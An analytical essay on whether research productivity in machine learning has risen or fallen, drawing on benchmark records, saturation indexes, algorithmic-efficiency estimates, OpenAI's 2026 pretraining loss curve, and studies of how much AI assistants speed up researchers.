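We can also look at how much each new record improves on the last one. *Power-Law Trends in Speedrunning and Machine Learning* (Erdil and Sevilla, 2023), which also covers speedrunning (finishing computer games as fast as possible), uses 1,552 record improvements on 435 machine learning benchmarks up to November 2021. Erdil and Sevilla converted each error rate p to log odds, the logarithm of p ÷ (1 − p). On this scale, going from 98% to 99% accuracy counts for almost as much as going from 80% to 90%, so the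 100% ceiling distorts the comparison much less.

Even so, the improvements shrank. On average, the size of the t-th improvement was proportional to t^(−0.57), so the fifth was about 40% as large as the first, and the tenth about 27% as large. For a model with 80% accuracy, a typical first improvement would raise accuracy to about 83%, and a typical tenth improvement to only about 81%.

Records can get smaller without progress slowing if they come more often. For example, if twice as many groups publish results, they may report the same total gain in twice as many steps, each half the size. But Erdil and Sevilla found that the time between records was roughly constant or grew slowly. On their fitted curve, the second five improvements add up to about half as much as the first five. If both sets take the same time and the number of researchers doesn't change, progress per researcher halves.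 If the number of researchers doubles from the first set to the second, progress per researcher falls by three-quarters.

This supports Besiroglu's finding, using a different dataset and a scale that allows for score ceilings. The support isn't fully independent, since both studies use published benchmark results from much the same period. Erdil and Sevilla also didn't measure research effort, so gains could again be shrinking partly because people lost interest in older benchmarks.

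The averages hide some large jumps. Under Erdil and Sevilla's model, roughly one record in 50 should be an improvement ten times the recent size. Ott and colleagues sorted 1,079 record histories by shape and found that 460 most resembled steady growth, 378 levelled off early, and 241 stayed nearly flat before rising sharply. Research productivity on a benchmark in the last group would look very low if measurement stopped just before the rise.

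Most results don't set a record. Martínez-Plumed, Barredo and colleagues (2021), in *Research community dynamics behind popular AI benchmarks*, studied about 2,000 results on 25 benchmarks, or around 80 per benchmark. In Erdil and Sevilla's much larger collection, no benchmark had more than 13 record improvements.

Martínez-Plumed and colleagues grouped researchers and institutions into communities and compared their performance. Communities that kept working on a benchmark and included several institutions of different kinds were more likely to improve the record. Ott and colleagues, summarising the study, say these communities were mainly long-term partnerships between American or Asian universities and large technology companies such as Google or Facebook.

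A field could therefore gain thousands of authors without gaining many people in a position to set a record. Suppose 100 researchers belong to record-setting groups and improve a benchmark by the same amount every year. If the rest of the field grows from 100 people to 1,900, average progress per researcher falls tenfold, even though the people setting the records are as productive as ever. Whether the others are wasting their effort is a different matter. Some of them may be testing ideas that the record-setters later use, or working on something that no benchmark measures. (Martínez-Plumed and colleagues caution that their results can't be extrapolated beyond the popular benchmarks they chose.)

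### Benchmarks that no longer separate the best models

In 2023 Erdil and Sevilla concluded that machine learning benchmarks were generally far from their best possible scores. They expected progress to slow as models approached those scores, but saw no sign of this. Their data end in 2021, and their conclusion is now out of date for many language benchmarks.

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, examined 60 language-model benchmarks and found high or very high saturation in 29 of them. They call a benchmark saturated when its scores can't reliably separate the best models and those scores are close to the highest that seems achievable. They measure this with an index that runs from 0 to 1:

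index = exp(−(gap ÷ uncertainty)²)

The gap is the difference between the best score and the fifth-best. The uncertainty is the standard error of that difference, which depends on the scores and the number of questions. The index is close to 1 when the gap is small compared with the uncertainty. An index of at least 0.7 counts as high saturation.

The figure of 29 depends heavily on how Akhtar and colleagues treat the number of questions in a test. They use its square root to keep a few enormous tests from dominating the results, so a test with 10,000 questions counts as if it had 100. If the top model scores 90% on that test and the fifth scores 88%, the uncertainty is 4.4 points and the index is 0.82, which is high. If they used all 10,000 questions, the uncertainty would be 0.44 points, the 2-point gap would be easy to detect, and the index would be almost zero.

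When Akhtar and colleagues made this change, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same band, out of five, but their order from most to least saturated stayed much the same. The study is therefore better evidence about which benchmarks are more saturated than about exactly how many are saturated.

The index also doesn't measure how high the scores are. Five models bunched together at 40% would produce a high value, even though models could still improve a lot on the test. Akhtar and colleagues call this stagnation and say it is often hard to tell from saturation. A new kind of model can end the stagnation and make the benchmark useful again.

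Saturation affected 55% of benchmarks released more than five years ago and 43% of those from the past two years, but the trend was not statistically significant. Keeping the test questions private made little difference, but benchmarks curated by experts took longer to saturate.

Vision tests have similar problems. Akhtar and colleagues note that most new models now score close to the maximum on ImageNet. MMGist, a study quoted in the newsletter The Aggregate Digest, examined 18 widely used tests of models that handle both images and text. It found that models already scored close to the maximum on many of the questions, and that many questions didn't depend on the image.

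Once a benchmark is saturated, the gain in score per researcher falls towards zero, whatever the researchers achieve. A laboratory could build a far more capable model and raise the score by only half a point. Even that gain may not be real progress, since Ott and colleagues warn that late gains increasingly come from over-optimising for peculiarities of the test that don't carry over to other data.

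### Replacing an old test with a harder one

When a benchmark saturates, researchers usually write a harder one. Language models now get more than 90% on MMLU, a popular test of knowledge across many subjects. In response, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026) introduces Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions at the limits of human knowledge.

A harder test makes differences between models visible again, but its scores can't be compared directly with scores on the old test. If the best model's score rises over one year from 90% to 92% on an old test and from 10% to 40% on a new one, the same researchers have gained 2 points by one measure and 30 by the other. Someone who switched tests that year would think that research productivity had jumped 15-fold. Converting the scores to log odds doesn't solve the problem, because the gain on the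 new test is still about seven times as large.

The timing of benchmark replacements also biases the results. Researchers tend to abandon a test when scores stop rising, and to design its successor so that current models do badly on it. A series that always switches to the newest test will measure each one while its scores are rising quickly, which could hide a real fall in research productivity. Staying with the old tests will show a fall even if there isn't one. This would make Besiroglu's calculation harder to repeat for 2026, since many of the benchmarks used in 2020 have little room left for improvement and newer ones don't go back far enough.

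Running the same models on both tests links them only loosely. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* explains that model rankings tend to carry over from one dataset to another, but scores do not. The overlap can therefore show that a 2026 model is better than a 2020 model, but not how much better, which is needed to measure progress per researcher. Combining many benchmarks into a single index, as Douglas and Verstyuk (2025) do, makes the result less dependent on any one test, but someone still has to decide how many points on one test equal a point on another.

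## What does the falling computing cost of a given result show per researcher?

The computing needed to reach a given accuracy in image recognition halved about every nine months between 2012 and 2022. But the number of authors grew so quickly that efficiency growth per author fell steeply. Language models probably followed the same pattern until 2025. One stage of their training began improving much faster in 2026, but there are no public figures for how many researchers worked on it.

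Algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the computing needed for a fixed result, has no ceiling, unlike benchmark scores, because researchers can keep halving the computing after accuracy has almost stopped rising. They can also keep tracking efficiency after a test goes out of fashion, by training a new model on the old test and measuring the computing it needs to match the old score.

### Image recognition from 2012 to 2022

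Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, found that the computing needed to match AlexNet's accuracy fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, halving about every 16 months. Hardware improving at the pace of Moore's Law would have become 11 times as efficient over the same period. The two gains multiply, so together they would have cut the cost of matching AlexNet's accuracy about 480-fold.

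This method gives different answers depending on which accuracy we fix. Suppose a 2012 method reaches 80% accuracy with 100 units of computing and 85% with 10,000, but can't reach 90% with any amount. A 2022 method needs 10 units for 80%, 100 for 85% and 1,000 for 90%. Efficiency has risen 10-fold at the lowest accuracy, 100-fold at the middle and infinitely at the highest. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) calculated in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* that Hernandez and Brown's estimate could vary by about a factor of ten, depending on whether the target was easy or difficult.

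Erdil and Besiroglu instead used the published results of 124 models tested on ImageNet. They fitted an equation in which accuracy depends on the computing used for training, the number of training images and the year. If a later model was more accurate than an earlier one trained with the same computing and the same number of images, they attributed the difference to better algorithms. They then converted that difference into the extra computing the older method would have needed to match it.

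On this measure, efficiency doubled every nine months, growing about 2.5-fold a year. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 4 to 25 months, and includes Hernandez and Brown's estimate of 16 months. Erdil and Besiroglu left out later re-implementations of old models, partly because modern software libraries might have improved the models' results. Hernandez and Brown relied on re-implementations, so better tooling may have affected their figures.

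In a summary of their paper *Revisiting algorithmic progress* (2022), Erdil and Besiroglu attribute roughly 45% of the progress in image classification to better algorithms, 45% to more computing and 10% to more data. So more than half of the gain in accuracy would have come from bigger training runs, but dividing a benchmark score by the number of researchers counts all of it as the researchers' output.

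### High returns, but less growth per author

Erdil and colleagues compared the nine-month doubling time with the number of people publishing on the subject, counting every author with a paper that OpenAlex, a database of research papers, listed under both computer vision and deep learning. They divided the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of the number of authors and got 1.45. A fuller statistical estimate of r, the returns to research, had a median of 1.44 and a 90% range of 0.82 to 2.42.

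An r of 1.44 looks healthy. It means that 1% more researchers would eventually make image recognition 1.44% more efficient, whereas the figure for the whole American economy is only about 0.3. Yet the same data imply that growth per author collapsed:

- Efficiency doubled every 9 months.
- Efficiency grew 1.45 times as fast as the number of authors, so authors doubled every 9 × 1.45 = 13 months.
- If efficiency kept growing at the same rate while the number of authors doubled, growth per author halved every 13 months.

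The table applies these rates to an imaginary field that starts with 100 authors.

| Month | Authors | Efficiency | Doublings of efficiency per year | Doublings per year per 100 authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| 13 | 200 | 2.7 | 1.33 | 0.67 |
| 26 | 400 | 7.4 | 1.33 | 0.33 |
| 39 | 800 | 20 | 1.33 | 0.17 |

The two results are compatible because r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of the number of authors, while research productivity is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the number of authors itself. In the table, efficiency always grows 1.45 times as fast as the number of authors, so r stays constant. But the number of authors has to double every 13 months to keep efficiency growing at the same rate, so research productivity falls.

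A higher r means the field needs less growth in researchers to sustain its progress. To keep efficiency doubling every nine months, the number of authors would have to double every 2.7 months if r is 0.3, or every 13 months if r is 1.45. Growth per author falls in both cases, and would at any finite r, as long as efficiency grows steadily and the number of authors keeps rising.

Growth per author is the right measure of whether output per researcher rose or fell, and it fell. The value of r is more useful for predicting what would happen if a field kept hiring. It also shows how absolute gains would change, since an r above 1 means that efficiency grows faster than the number of authors. In the table, the absolute gain per author rises by 36% every 13 months, so someone who shares DeLong's objection to measuring progress in percentages could say that output per author rose, although percentages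 are the more natural measure of efficiency.

Efficiency may not have grown steadily. Erdil and Besiroglu's equation uses one rate of improvement for the whole decade, so it can't show whether progress sped up or slowed down. But progress could not have sped up enough to match the growth in the number of authors, which doubled every 13 months and so rose nearly 600-fold in ten years. If efficiency was doubling every nine months in 2012, it would have had to double every 11 hours by 2022 to keep growth per author constant.

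### How much the author count matters

The 600-fold rise in authors is so large partly because few people were publishing on deep learning for vision in 2012. A vision researcher who switched to neural networks in 2014 also counts as a new author, even after a decade of work on the same problems.

A broader group, AI authors on arXiv, grew about 46-fold over 13 years, doubling every 28 months. That is about 3.1 times the nine months that efficiency takes to double, compared with 1.45 times for the narrower group. With the broader group, efficiency growth per author falls by about a quarter each year, instead of nearly half. This is near the top of the range of annual declines, 4% to 26%, that Besiroglu found using benchmark scores.

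The broader count makes the returns look higher and their fall less steep. It probably includes too many people, since most AI authors don't work on vision, while the narrower count misses people who were working on vision using other methods. The true figure may well lie between them, but growth per author fell by either count.

The estimate of r is less secure. Erdil and colleagues had only one observation of progress in vision, the average doubling time, so they combined it with assumptions about which values were plausible. They warn that the results are sensitive to those assumptions and that the published range doesn't capture all the uncertainty. With their author count and the ends of the confidence interval for the efficiency doubling time, 4 and 25 months, the growth-rate ratio ranges from 0.5 to 3.3. If efficiency grows steadily, the rate at which growth per author falls is the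 same across this range, because it depends only on how fast the number of authors rises.

The data also don't show why growth per author fell. Erdil and colleagues' 90% range for λ, which measures crowding in the Jones equation, is 0.29 to 6.0, and their range for β, which measures rising difficulty, is 0.22 to 4.1. These ranges are too wide to tell whether crowding was severe or absent, or whether problems got slightly or much harder.

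They found a similar result for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. Between 2015 and 2019, the amount of practice programs needed to reach a given level of performance halved every 11 months. This efficiency grew 1.66 times as fast as the number of authors, which therefore doubled about every 18 months. The measure counts practice instead of computing, but the same reasoning applies.

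### Language models and the size of the training run

For language models, researchers often use a fixed pretraining loss instead of a fixed accuracy. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a large body of text. Loss measures how badly it predicts.

In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Ho and colleagues fitted an equation much like the one for vision to data on language models from 2012 to 2023. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), in which Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues collect the main estimates, reports that they found pretraining efficiency grew about threefold a year. It also reports that better algorithms cut the time needed to match the loss of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, a similar rate of about 2.5-fold a year.

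Gundlach and colleagues argued in 2025 that the rate at which pretraining efficiency improves depends on the size of the training run. They estimated gains of about 1.5-fold a year for small runs and 2.5-fold for the largest. Over five years, those rates compound to less than 8-fold and nearly 100-fold.

This can happen because some methods are only worth using with a lot of computing. Erdil and Besiroglu describe an experiment in which Andrej Karpathy added modern techniques to a small image-recognition network from 1989 and cut its error rate by more than half without extra computing or data. But when he tried a miniature transformer with no more computing than the 1989 network had used, it performed poorly, even though the transformer is a great advance with the computing of a modern data centre.

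An efficiency estimate for the largest models partly reflects the decision to train larger models. If a company tests a new method on one model and then uses it to train a model ten times the size, the method may save a larger share of the computing than it did in the test, even though nobody has improved it. This makes it harder to separate the effect of ideas from the effect of hardware, which was the reason for measuring algorithmic efficiency.

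Two later estimates cover all of a model's development, including training after pretraining. Whitfill and colleagues put the gain at 3.5-fold a year in 2025, and Ho put it at 10-fold a year in 2026.

Progress per person depends on how quickly the workforce grew. The best available figures are for total staff at the leading AI companies. That number grew 2- to 3-fold a year between 2023 and 2025, according to the research group Epoch AI. An earlier estimate for OpenAI and Anthropic gives the same range for 2022 to 2024. The last column of the table divides the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of staff, using threefold growth for the lower figure and twofold for the higher.

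| Estimate | What it covers | Efficiency gain per year | Doubling time | Efficiency growth ÷ staff growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues, 2025 | Pretraining, small runs | 1.5-fold | 21 months | 0.4–0.6 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, 2025 | Pretraining, largest runs | 2.5-fold | 9 months | 0.8–1.3 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Pretraining | 3-fold | 8 months | 1.0–1.6 |
| Whitfill and colleagues, 2025 | Whole development process | 3.5-fold | 7 months | 1.1–1.8 |
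| Ho, 2026 | Whole development process | 10-fold | 4 months | 2.1–3.3 |

The ratio varies about eightfold across the estimates. But whichever row is right, efficiency growth per employee fell by between a half and two-thirds every year if efficiency grew at a steady rate. For growth per employee to stay constant while staff doubled every year, a threefold efficiency gain in the first year would have to be followed by a 9-fold gain in the second and an 81-fold gain in the third.

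Most of the difference between the 2024 estimate of 3-fold a year and the 2026 estimate of 10-fold a year could come from what each estimate covers. Even if all of it were acceleration, the number of doublings a year would have risen only from 1.6 to 3.3. Staff growing 2- to 3-fold a year would have multiplied 4- to 9-fold over the same two years, so yearly doublings per employee would still have fallen by about half or more.

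Using total staff may exaggerate the fall, because it includes people who sell and support products, and companies may have hired them faster than researchers. If the number of researchers grew by only 50% a year while efficiency grew at a steady rate, efficiency growth per researcher would fall by a third a year.

Efficiency may also have grown faster than outsiders think. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues note that estimates of the computing used to train models since 2024 are uncertain. If outsiders overestimated computing more for newer models than for older ones, they underestimated the gain in efficiency.

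### The fall in pretraining loss in 2026

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's record of pretraining loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), hoping that AI developers would agree on common safety standards based on it. Companies rarely release such data, but Kaplan responded in December with Anthropic's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026).

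The record uses log-perplexity. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains this measure with the sentence "I really like chocolate". We give the model the first three words and look up the probability it assigned to "chocolate". We do this for every token in the test, take the negative natural logarithm of each probability, and average the results to get the loss. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 37% would have a loss of 1, and a probability of 45% would give a loss of 0.8. *OpenAI首席科学家称深度学习研究或于2027年前后出现「雪崩式」加速* (2026), from the Chinese news site 虎嗅网, reports that GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and recent models below 0.8.

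METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, fitted two straight lines to the losses of 13 OpenAI models, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast (Cotra and Denain, 2026, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*). Standard scaling laws, which relate loss to the computing and data used in training, would have suggested a slowdown.

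If we treat equal falls in loss as equal amounts of progress, OpenAI would have needed 7.1 times as many researchers in the later period for progress per researcher to stay the same despite the acceleration. The midpoints of the two periods are about two years apart. If the workforce doubled each year, it was four times as large by the later period, and progress per researcher rose by almost 80%. If it tripled each year, it was nine times as large, and progress per researcher fell by about a fifth. The staff estimates are therefore consistent with either a large rise or a moderate fall, and they stop in 2025, before the acceleration began.

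Some of the work behind the 2026 gains may also have been done earlier. The LessWrong user gw argues in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that OpenAI had failed for two years to scale up pretraining, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. gw doesn't claim this explanation is definitely right, only that other explanations need to beat it. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition. If we spread the 2026 gains over those two years, METR's lines give an average fall of about 0.06 a year, which is less than three times the earlier rate. Staff growing 2- to 3-fold a year would have outpaced that, so progress per person would have fallen.

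According to the same argument, OpenAI had unused computing power to draw on. Loss can fall because of a better method or a bigger training run, and OpenAI's chart doesn't show how much computing each model used. Raschka would like to see the results plotted against the computing used. Without that, we can't use the record to work out how much algorithmic efficiency improved, so it isn't directly comparable with the estimates in the table above.

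Early progress may look slow partly because of how it was measured. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports a concern that the figures may not account for a change, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, in how OpenAI's models split text into tokens. If the new method uses a tenth fewer tokens for the same text, each token contains more to predict, so the loss of an equally good model would rise from 0.91 to about 1.01. Without a correction, this would hide real progress in the early period and make the later improvement look more sudden. OpenAI also acknowledges that its test sample is small. Mowshowitz doubts that the acceleration is an artefact of measurement but thinks it possible.

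A bigger problem for measuring output per researcher is that loss doesn't measure any of the progress made after pretraining. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of overall capability. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. Mowshowitz notes that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, nearly three years apart, and concludes that almost all of OpenAI's progress in that time came from later stages of training. Dividing the small improvement in loss by all of OpenAI's researchers would count the people who built o3 as having produced almost nothing.

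In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov measured how much capability rose among downloadable models with the same loss. Their scores rose 52% as fast as those of the best downloadable models overall, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%. Ivanov isn't sure that the result applies to private models like OpenAI's. If it does, tracking loss alone misses about half of the progress.

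Broader measures haven't shown the same break in trend. According to the Swedish news site Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR hypothesizes that this is because models differ in how well they use longer outputs. If we measured progress by overall capability, the speed-up in 2026 would be smaller, and staff growth could more easily cancel it out.

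The 2026 figures could mark the first clear rise in progress per researcher, regardless of how much AI assistants contributed to it, or they could be another case of a growing workforce producing more in total but less per person. To find out, we would need to know how many people worked on pretraining at OpenAI in the same months as the loss measurements and how much computing they used, but OpenAI has published neither figure.

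## What direct evidence shows that tools made researchers faster?

The best direct evidence that tools made researchers faster concerns AI assistants, and nearly all of it dates from 2025 and 2026. Scientists posted roughly 7% to 25% more papers after their writing began to show signs of AI use, though nobody has shown that AI was the cause. At Anthropic, which makes Claude, models improved about twice as fast in the year to October 2026 as in the previous year and a half. The evidence for frameworks and shared code is weaker. Researchers clearly adopted them, but how much time these tools saved is much less clear.

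Some of this evidence measures how much people produce, such as papers or lines of code. Some measures the time a tool saves on a task, and some measures progress in the technology itself. These measures can differ a lot. A researcher with an AI assistant could write twice as much code, save two hours a week and still build a model no better than the last one.

### How far code sharing spread

Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, used language models to check 56,800 papers from five leading AI conferences between 2014 and 2024. Among the 52,328 papers that reported experiments, the share with open code rose from 13% to 69%, and the share with both open code and public data from 11% to 64%. Much of this increase was apparently voluntary, since code sharing was already growing by about 4 percentage points a year before 2019, when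 the first of the five conferences gave authors a checklist of what to document.

These figures measure activity. Shared code should also save time, but Coakley and colleagues counted papers and didn't measure time. Their closest measure of a benefit is an estimate of how many papers another team could reproduce. They took success rates from an earlier study, in which researchers reproduced six of seven papers that had both code and data, and five of 15 that had only data. Applying those rates to each year's papers, they estimated that the reproducible share rose from 28% in 2014 to 64% in 2024.

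If that is right, the average paper has become more useful to other researchers in at least one respect. But the two success rates come from only 22 papers, and their 95% confidence intervals overlap (about 49% to 97% with code and 15% to 58% without it).

Shared code doesn't always run. Coakley and colleagues cite an attempt to run the code from 601 computer science papers, which succeeded for 48.3% of them. They also cite Raff, who rebuilt the methods of 255 papers from scratch and reproduced 63.4%. To work out how much time shared code saves, we would need to know how many hours it takes to get existing code running and how many it takes to rebuild a method from scratch.

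Most of the evidence that frameworks made researchers faster is testimony from the people who built them. Neither the builders of Caffe and PyTorch nor Coakley and colleagues compared similar researchers with and without the tool. Such a comparison would be hard to arrange now, because few researchers would agree to spend a year writing their own GPU code.

### From a faster task to a more productive week

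Estimating the gain in total output from a speedup on one task requires knowing how much of the researcher's time that task takes. Suppose a researcher spends 12 hours of a 40-hour week, or 30%, writing code. A tool that doubles coding speed cuts this to 6 hours, so the same work takes 34 hours instead of 40. In a full week the researcher can then do 40 ÷ 34 = 1.18 times as much, a gain of 18%. Even if coding took no time, the other work would still take 28 hours, and the gain would be 43%.

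In general, if a task takes a share s of the week and a tool makes it g times as fast, total output is multiplied by

1 ÷ (1 − s + s/g)

The table gives the resulting gain in total output.

| Share of the week spent on the task | Task twice as fast | Task ten times as fast | Task takes no time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 18% | 37% | 43% |
| 50% | 33% | 82% | 100% |
| 80% | 67% | 257% | 400% |

Castellacci and colleagues describe a model in which AI speeds up some academic tasks but adds new ones, such as verifying its output. If our researcher saves 6 hours of coding but spends 2 checking the assistant's code, the week's work takes 36 hours, and the gain falls from 18% to 11%.

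The calculation assumes that every project needs the same mix of tasks as before. But when coding takes less effort, researchers may write code they would not have bothered with before, so their output of code can rise much more than their output of research.

### Do scientists write more papers after adopting AI?

Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, tested whether scientists post more papers once they start using AI to write. They collected 2.1 million preprints posted from January 2018 to June 2024 on arXiv, bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (mainly social science and law).

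Since few authors say whether they used AI, the researchers inferred it. They asked GPT-3.5 to rewrite abstracts from before ChatGPT existed and recorded which words became more or less common. They then estimated how much of each later abstract looked like the rewritten ones, and counted a paper as AI-assisted if that share was above 10%. They treated the date of an author's first AI-assisted paper as the date the author adopted AI, and compared adopters' monthly output before and after that date with the output of authors who had no AI-assisted papers.

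Adopters' output rose by 36.2% relative to non-adopters on arXiv, 52.9% on bioRxiv and 59.8% on SSRN. In the version published in *Science*, Kusumegi and colleagues also report that the arXiv authors in their study averaged 2.38 papers in 2022. Using a simpler form of the calculation, they estimated that output rose by 0.83 papers a year after adoption.

These counts give every coauthor full credit for a paper, but dividing the credit among coauthors gave similar results, so longer author lists don't seem to explain the gain. The sample covers only people who had already posted at least four papers between 2018 and 2021, so it leaves out most newcomers.

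Kusumegi and colleagues also excluded the core AI categories, including machine learning and computer vision, from the arXiv figure because the field was growing so fast that its growth could have been mistaken for an effect of the tools. When they included those papers, the estimate rose to about 48%. AI researchers may have gained more from the assistants, or the higher estimate may reflect the field's growth.

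Much of the gain may come from easier writing. On bioRxiv, output rose by 89% among authors with Asian names at Asian institutions, and by 40% among authors with Caucasian names at institutions in English-speaking countries. Names indicate a person's first language only roughly, but a gap this large would be hard to explain if the assistants mainly sped up experiments.

The study measures activity, and there are signs that the extra papers were weaker. More complex writing was associated with a higher chance of reaching a journal or conference among papers without detectable AI assistance, but a lower chance among AI-assisted papers.

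### Did the dating of adoption create the gain?

Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet (2026) argue in *Comment on Scientific production in the era of large language models* that this method would show a rise in output even if AI had no effect, because it uses the date of the first detected paper as the date of adoption.

Suppose an author's papers arrive at random, averaging one a month, and a useless detector flags 20% of them by chance. The author averages 0.8 unflagged papers and 0.2 flagged papers a month. The month just before the first flag can't contain any flagged papers, so it averages 0.8 papers. Later months can contain both kinds, so they average 1. Output appears to rise by 25%, although the author is working as before.

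Renault and colleagues simulated 100,000 authors whose output never changed on average. In 99.8% of cases, the standard statistical test wrongly indicated that output had risen after the first flag. When they chose the adoption dates at random instead, the error rate was about 5%, as expected.

They then rebuilt the arXiv analysis from the original data and replaced the AI detector with flags that contained no information about AI use. The table gives the average rise in log points, where 0.1 is a rise of about 11%.

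| What marked the date of "adoption" | Apparent rise in output |
|---|---|
| First paper flagged by the AI detector | 0.36 |
| First abstract containing "data", "paper" or "find" | 0.37 |
| First paper flagged at random | 0.30 |
| First paper flagged by the AI detector, before ChatGPT existed | 0.11 |

The word "data" predicted a surge in productivity about as well as AI did. Renault and colleagues conclude only that this method can't establish an effect of AI on output.

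Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *A robust association between LLM use and scientific productivity*, accept that the problem is real but argue that it doesn't explain the whole rise. They say the size of the false gain depends on the share of papers flagged, and that the comment's random flags didn't match their detector's rate. When they flagged papers at random at that rate, 14.7%, output was still 0.119 log points (about 13%) higher after the detector's flags than after the random ones.

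They also tried methods that avoid the problem. In one, they took authors who had an AI-assisted paper in 2023 and compared their output in the first half of 2024 with the first half of 2022. Their output was 17% higher in 2024, or 25% higher with a stricter detector. The same comparison on data from before ChatGPT found almost no change. But this method has no control group, so if everyone was posting more papers in 2024, that would count as part of the gain.

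Another method used a control group that included people who would adopt AI later. Their output would also rise once they did, so the comparison understates the gain. The estimated gain was 0.068 log points, or about 7%, which Kusumegi and colleagues describe as a lower bound.

It is a lower bound on the association, however, not on the effect of AI. A student with three finished projects might start using an AI assistant because they have three papers to write, and would have posted all three anyway. Kusumegi and colleagues say that none of their estimates should be read as causal. Other studies have the same weakness. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) cites a study by Filimonovic and colleagues that matched social and behavioural scientists with similar colleagues. It found that AI users had 15% higher output in 2023 and 36% higher output in 2024, but it also inferred AI use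 from the text.

I find the range of 7% to 25% more believable than the original 36%. Even if AI caused all of that gain, it would explain only part of the 41% rise in output among computer scientists who published in both 2021 and 2025. But assistants improved after mid-2024, when these data end, so their effect may have grown.

### A trial in which AI slowed programmers down

Researchers can test whether AI makes people faster by deciding at random when people can use it. In early 2025, METR did this with experienced open-source software developers, randomly assigning each of their tasks to be done with or without AI. Any large difference in completion times should therefore be due to the tool. This method measures time saved directly, unlike a count of papers or lines of code.

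According to Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, the developers took about 20% longer with AI but believed it had cut their time by about 20%.

The developers also wrote more code when they used AI. The ten who completed tasks both with and without AI wrote an estimated 1.83 times as many lines per task with it (confidence interval 1.22 to 2.57). If a task took 20% longer and produced 83% more lines, lines per hour rose by about half, so measuring productivity in lines of code would have shown a large gain even though the tool was slowing people down.

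The result may be weak evidence about machine learning researchers today. The participants were maintaining open-source software, not doing research, and Kwa attributes part of the misjudgement to inexperience with AI. The tools have also improved a lot since early 2025.

Kwa reports that METR could no longer run the same kind of trial for its 2026 follow-up because developers had come to strongly prefer working with AI. This suggests that they found AI useful, but it leaves us without an equally reliable measurement for the newer tools. If the people who benefit most refuse to work without AI, a trial of everyone else will probably underestimate the gain.

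The remaining evidence is mostly self-reported. Kwa reports that engineers and researchers in a METR survey estimated their gain from AI at around twofold on average, and that the median answer in a March 2026 survey of Anthropic staff was fourfold. The 2025 trial makes it hard to put much weight on such answers. In a review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) criticised the company's use of another staff survey, citing its sample size, the framing of its questions and the difficulty of getting accurate answers to such questions.

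### More than a day's work in a day

Epoch AI tried to measure the gain without asking engineers about it. It examined the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant, and had three AI models estimate how long an experienced engineer would need to make each change without AI. It then added up the estimates for each day one of 41 core contributors worked.

| Quarter | Working days | Days with at least 12 hours' worth of work | Days with at least 24 hours' worth |
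|---|---|---|---|
| April–June 2025 (partial) | 101 | 14.9% | 2.0% |
| July–September 2025 | 422 | 7.1% | 0.7% |
| October–December 2025 | 578 | 7.3% | 1.0% |
| January–March 2026 | 913 | 18.0% | 5.1% |
| April–June 2026 (partial) | 844 | 25.1% | 8.2% |

The last column suggests that the tools contributed to output, because nobody can do 24 hours of unassisted work in a normal working day. The rise from 2% to 8% is less certain than the later trend, because 2% of 101 days is only two days. From the third quarter of 2025, the share grew more than tenfold. Still, on three-quarters of days in the most recent quarter, contributors produced less than 12 hours' worth of work.

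Epoch AI converted activity into hours and treats the result as an upper limit on the time saved. An engineer who asks an assistant for a dashboard that would take 30 hours to build by hand might never have built it otherwise, so the assistant may have saved less than 30 hours. The estimates are also rough. For the typical change, the highest of the three was 2.5 times the lowest. They also cover only software engineering, which is just part of a machine learning researcher's work.

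### What is eight times as much code worth?

Anthropic reports in *When AI builds itself* that its engineers each contributed eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in the company's earlier years. Anthropic says this is "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

Kwa reasoned that if researchers spent half their time coding before AI and kept the same mix of tasks, even instant coding could only have doubled their output, including code. Since code output rose eightfold, they must have started writing more code for each piece of research.

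Kwa therefore used a standard formula from economics that allows for this:

research output = (code)^β × (other work)^(1−β)

Here β is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI. If β is 0.5 and other work stays the same, each doubling of code raises research output by 41%. An eightfold increase is three doublings, so research output rises by a factor of 8^0.5, or 2.83. (In the earlier example, where coding took 30% of the week and became twice as fast, the same formula gives a gain of 23% instead of 18%.)

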